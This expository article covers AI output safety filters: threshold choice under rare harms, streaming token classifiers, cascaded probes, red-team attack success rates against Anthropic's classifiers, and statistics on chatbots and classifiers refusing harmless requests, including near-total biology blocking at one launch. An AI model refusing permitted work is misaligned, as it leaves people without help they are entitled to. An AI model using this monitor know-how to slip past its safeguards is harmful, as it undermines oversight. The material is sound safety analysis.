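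OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports the area under the precision-recall curve for the newer version of the endpoint, which OpenAI measured when it released the model in September 2024. The areas range from 0.950 for sexual content down to 0.637 for threatening harassment. The document doesn't give the share of harmful texts in each category's test, and random scores would produce an area equal to that share. A low area could therefore mean that the category is hard to recognise or just that it is rare in the test.

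### Choosing a threshold

Harmful outputs are much rarer in a product than in a test set, so even an accurate filter can flag more harmless outputs than harmful ones. Suppose 1 in 1,000 outputs is harmful, and a filter catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of a million outputs, it flags 950 of the 1,000 harmful ones and 9,990 harmless ones, so only about 9% of its flags are correct.

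If the filter wrongly flagged only 0.05% of harmless outputs and still caught as many harmful ones, the share of flagged outputs that are harmful would rise to 66%. Alternatively, flagged outputs could go through a second check. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, 90% of the outputs that failed both checks would be harmful, and the two checks together would catch 90% of all harmful outputs.

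Being right in 9% of cases may be good enough if a missed case is very costly. Let $C_f$ be the cost of blocking a harmless output and $C_m$ the cost of letting a harmful one through. Blocking an output that is harmful with probability $p$ is worthwhile when

$$p>\frac{C_f}{C_f+C_m}$$

If missing a harmful output is 999 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the filter should block any output whose probability of being harmful is above 0.001. That threshold might be reasonable for instructions for making a biological weapon, but it would be far too low for mild insults.

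The rule requires a true probability, and a guard's score, like Perspective's, may not be one. About 41% of the examples in ShieldGemma's test set were harmful. If a score of 0.9 meant a 90% chance of harm in that set, it would mean only a 1.3% chance in a product where 1 in 1,000 outputs is harmful, by the same calculation as for Perspective.

Developers can avoid estimating these probabilities by limiting false alarms directly. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic did this for two classifiers, one checking the user's request and the other the answer. The researchers tried many pairs of thresholds and chose the pair that caught the most attacks within set limits on false alarms. For example, the filter could raise refusals by no more than half a percentage point on longer conversations from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations.

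An early prototype filter that prioritized security refused about 44% of traffic on Anthropic's chatbot site. An improved version with the same written rules refused about 1.74%. A third version, whose rules covered only chemical weapons, increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points.

A threshold chosen on one collection of text can flag a different share of another. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, set two later Anthropic systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. The systems refused 0.073% and 0.038% of production traffic. Thresholds can also go out of date. OpenAI warns developers that they may need to recalibrate theirs as it upgrades the model behind its endpoint. Unannounced changes to Perspective caused researchers the same problem.

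### Checking an answer while it streams

Chatbots usually display an answer as they write it. OpenAI's moderation endpoint returns its scores only once the answer is complete, so an application that uses it must either delay the answer or show text before it has been checked.

Anthropic's classifiers score the text at every token. Sharma and colleagues trained theirs to predict from each unfinished answer whether the complete one would be harmful, and the system stops the answer as soon as a score passes the threshold. Since it can't take back text that the user has already read, what matters is the highest score so far:

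$$M_t=\max_{1\le\tau\le t}P(\text{harmful}\mid x_{\le\tau})$$

The maximum token score can only rise as an answer gets longer, so long answers are more likely to trigger a false alarm. If each token had an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of crossing the threshold by mistake, the system would interrupt about 1% of harmless 1,000-token answers. Cunningham and colleagues reduced the problem by averaging scores over 16 consecutive tokens in training and using a running average in operation, so that one odd token can't stop an answer.

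Cunningham and colleagues also changed how the classifier learns to score the opening of an answer. If a harmful answer and a harmless one begin with the same innocent paragraph, a classifier trained in the ordinary way would score that paragraph at 0.5, the chance that the complete answer will be harmful. Methods such as FUDGE need that kind of forecast because they steer each word, but a filter that only stops answers can wait until something harmful appears. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave tokens more weight in training when the classifier judged the text at that point to be more harmful. This lets the classifier score innocent openings as harmless, since they count for little in training, while confident false alarms are penalized heavily.

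*ProbGuard* (2026) uses the chatbot's token probabilities over the first ten steps of a response to estimate the chance that the rest will be unsafe. The paper reports that this kept the success rate of six kinds of attack to 1% or less.

### Reducing the computing cost

Sharma and colleagues estimated that Anthropic's first classifiers added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the chatbot. Cunningham and colleagues improved detection by judging each answer together with the question, because an answer can look harmless by itself. This increased the classifiers' own compute by half, so the researchers added a first check that uses less compute and sent only suspicious conversations to the full classifier.

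If $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the costs of the two checks and $e$ is the share of traffic sent on to the second, the average cost is

$$c_1+e\,c_2$$

The first version of this design used a small language model that needed about a third as much compute as the second classifier and sent it about 10% of traffic. Together, the two used $\frac13+0.1\approx0.43$ times the compute of running the second classifier on everything.

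The current version replaces the small language model with a linear probe. The probe uses the same kind of formula as a simple moral classifier, but its input is the activations the chatbot has already computed at each token rather than a separate sentence embedding. In Cunningham and colleagues' example, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small guard model. Because the first check adds almost no computation and sends on 5.5% of traffic, the total computation falls to about 0.055, an eighth of the earlier figure. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a total of roughly 1% of the computation needed to run the chatbot.

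OpenAI also checks some traffic in two stages. According to Cunningham and colleagues, its first classifier detects sensitive topics such as biology, and a second one that uses more compute then examines those conversations.

Anthropic tested detection by paying people to try to extract dangerous information. The third column shows how many attacks produced substantial answers to most of the test questions.

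| Anthropic system | Relative computing cost | Serious failures per 1,000 test queries | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for question and answer | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for both | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first | 28% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe first | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The evidence that the filters now need less computation is much stronger than the evidence that they detect more. The failure rates are based on only 13, 2, 5 and 1 successful attacks. If the last system had failed at the first system's rate, its testers would have found about 3.7 successful attacks on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The rewards and test questions also changed between systems. Determined users can sometimes defeat such filters, and Anthropic writes that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust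 defences.

Anthropic also says that refusals of harmless queries fell by 87%. That figure comes from comparing a refusal rate of 0.05% of queries with the 0.38-percentage-point increase in refusals from 2025, which was measured on a sample of 5,000 whole conversations. In Cunningham and colleagues' table, refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%. The 0.05% also includes any refused queries that really were harmful. If the filter catches 95% of those, at most about 1 in 1,900 queries were harmful in the areas it covers.

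### What instruction training has changed

Training a model to follow instructions and decline some requests removes much of the toxic text that needed filtering in 2020. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the instruction-trained Llama had a much lower toxicity probability than the base models, though it was still 63% after toxic prompts. This is weak evidence, but direct comparisons are scarce.

Refusal training now works nearly every time on plainly worded prohibited requests. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* reports that Claude Opus 4.1 responded harmlessly to 98.76% of such requests, up from 97.27% for Opus 4. Training is far less effective against people trying to get around it. Sharma and colleagues ran a sample of their paid testers' queries against different versions of the same system. Attacks succeeded about 16% of the time on a model trained only to be helpful and 14% on one also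 trained to be harmless. Adding a classifier for requests reduced the success rate to 2%, and adding another for answers reduced it to 0.5%.

These percentages understate the general effect of training because the testers wrote their queries to get past a trained model. The classifiers made a similar difference on a separate set of automatically generated attacks. The trained model blocked 14% of these attacks on its own and 95% with the classifiers.

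A filter around a well-trained chatbot therefore mainly needs to catch rare, deliberate attempts to obtain dangerous help. Abusive output is still a concern for products built on base models or lightly trained ones, and OpenAI's endpoint has four categories for harassment and hate. Refusals also create a new kind of false alarm. OpenAI warns that its endpoint can flag a chatbot's refusal that discusses the harmful subject.

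### Refusals of harmless requests

A chatbot can refuse a harmless request, or a classifier can block it. Anthropic measures the chatbot's own refusals in its system cards. The figures for later models come from *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a commentary that quotes Anthropic's card, and *Section 8*, an unofficial summary of the Mythos Preview card.

| Model | Harmless responses to prohibited requests | Refusals of harmless requests |
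|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.27% | 0.05% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 98.76% | 0.08% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99.78% | 0.23% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.27% | 0.71% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 97.84% | 0.06% |

The models that were safest on prohibited requests also refused harmless requests most often. But Anthropic has changed the tests over time, so small differences between rows mean little. For example, the commentary gives 0.13% for Opus 4.1, while the model's own card gives 0.08%.

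In June 2026 Anthropic reported a similar trade-off in one set of cybersecurity tests, where Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. The trade-off isn't inevitable, since Anthropic reported a month later that Claude Opus 5 had both a high rate of harmless responses and one of the lowest rates of needless refusal among recent models.

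A filter's false-alarm rate can also be low overall but high in one subject. If 1% of requests concern biology and the filter wrongly blocks 5% of those, these errors affect 0.05% of all requests. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers' false alarms were more noticeable on chemistry questions than on general traffic.

False refusals can be common in a sensitive field. In an outside test, *BioFirewall* (2026) gave three Claude models a set of biological sequences, some toxins and some harmless. Sonnet 5 refused 82.8% of the toxins and 37.6% of the harmless sequences. Opus 4.8 told them apart much better, refusing 76.4% of the toxins and 6.6% of the rest, while Haiku 4.5 refused almost nothing. If 1 in 1,000 sequences in real use were a toxin, only about 1 in 450 of Sonnet 5's refusals would be for a toxin.

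Anthropic accepted an even higher rate when it released Claude Fable 5. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company blocked almost all biology queries at launch because it judged that misuse could be catastrophic. Anthropic later rewrote the classifier's rules to allow more harmless uses and retrained the classifier, which cut blocked biology queries by about 85% in its own tests. The company says the new classifier still generally catches dangerous requests, but it gives no detection rate from before or after the change. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design remain blocked, including those from legitimate researchers who lack special access.

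### Prohibited content instead of moral scores

None of these systems uses a general moral score. ShieldGemma has six categories and OpenAI's endpoint has 13. Anthropic's classifiers learn from a "constitution", written rules that list permitted and prohibited content in areas such as chemical weapons. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), an open guard model, also starts from a detailed constitution, but it returns only a verdict of safe or unsafe and the most relevant category. Companies keep some details of their filters secret, so one could be using a moral score without having publicly documented it.

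The developers give practical reasons for using written rules. *ShieldGemma* argues that explicit policies help people label examples consistently. Sharma and colleagues value being able to respond to a new threat by rewriting the rules and generating new training data. Written rules also let a company say which rule an answer broke, which a user can dispute more easily than a score of -0.3 on an axis between "murder" and "thank".

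Moral scores would also flag the wrong texts, such as a story about stealing from a grandmother's purse, which fits none of OpenAI's 13 categories. The category for illicit acts covers advice on how to commit them, such as how to shoplift, but not stories about people who do. A recipe for a nerve agent might consist of calm instructions to weigh, heat and filter, and there is no obvious reason why a score built from verbs like "murder" and "slander" would rate it as bad. OpenAI's violence category comes closest to a filter for non-normative text, because it includes any depiction of death or injury. In OpenAI's example, a frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence.

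### Interrupted answers and altered ones

The side effects of these filters differ from those measured in laboratories. Token filters and reweighting can make every sentence slightly less fluent or less varied. A filter that only blocks answers does not change the ones it passes. If 99.95% of exchanges pass, the KL divergence over all traffic is 0.0005 nats, which is negligible compared with up to 2.26 nats for best-of-25 sampling. But a user whose requests all fall in a blocked subject gets no answers from that model.

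Rejection sampling draws another answer, which helps little when the request itself is the problem. Anthropic often passes the request to a weaker model instead. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, classifiers check every request to Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, along with any files and search results the model reads. Anthropic passes risky biology requests from Opus 5.5 to Opus 5, and can pass risky cybersecurity requests from either model to Opus 4.8. Attempts to extract a model's hidden reasoning get no answer. Anthropic tells users of Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 to expect frequent switches in cybersecurity work.

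An answer from a weaker model may be fluent but less useful, so perplexity and distinct-n wouldn't detect the loss. A filter can also block an answer partway through, and Anthropic then charges for the text already written. The original request stays in the conversation, so a user who switches back to the stronger model may trigger the block again.

Checking an answer probably adds only a short delay. Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, estimate that their company's planned chip would return a guard model's result within a millisecond, 38 to 39 times faster than a current Nvidia processor. That implies a delay of about 40 milliseconds or less on existing hardware, though the company has a commercial interest in the comparison.

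Users can see when Anthropic's filters act because they get a notice that the model has switched, and the answer carries the name of the model that wrote it. Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* says that developers can also tell a classifier's block from a refusal by the model. Someone whose harmless request is filtered can therefore report the error.
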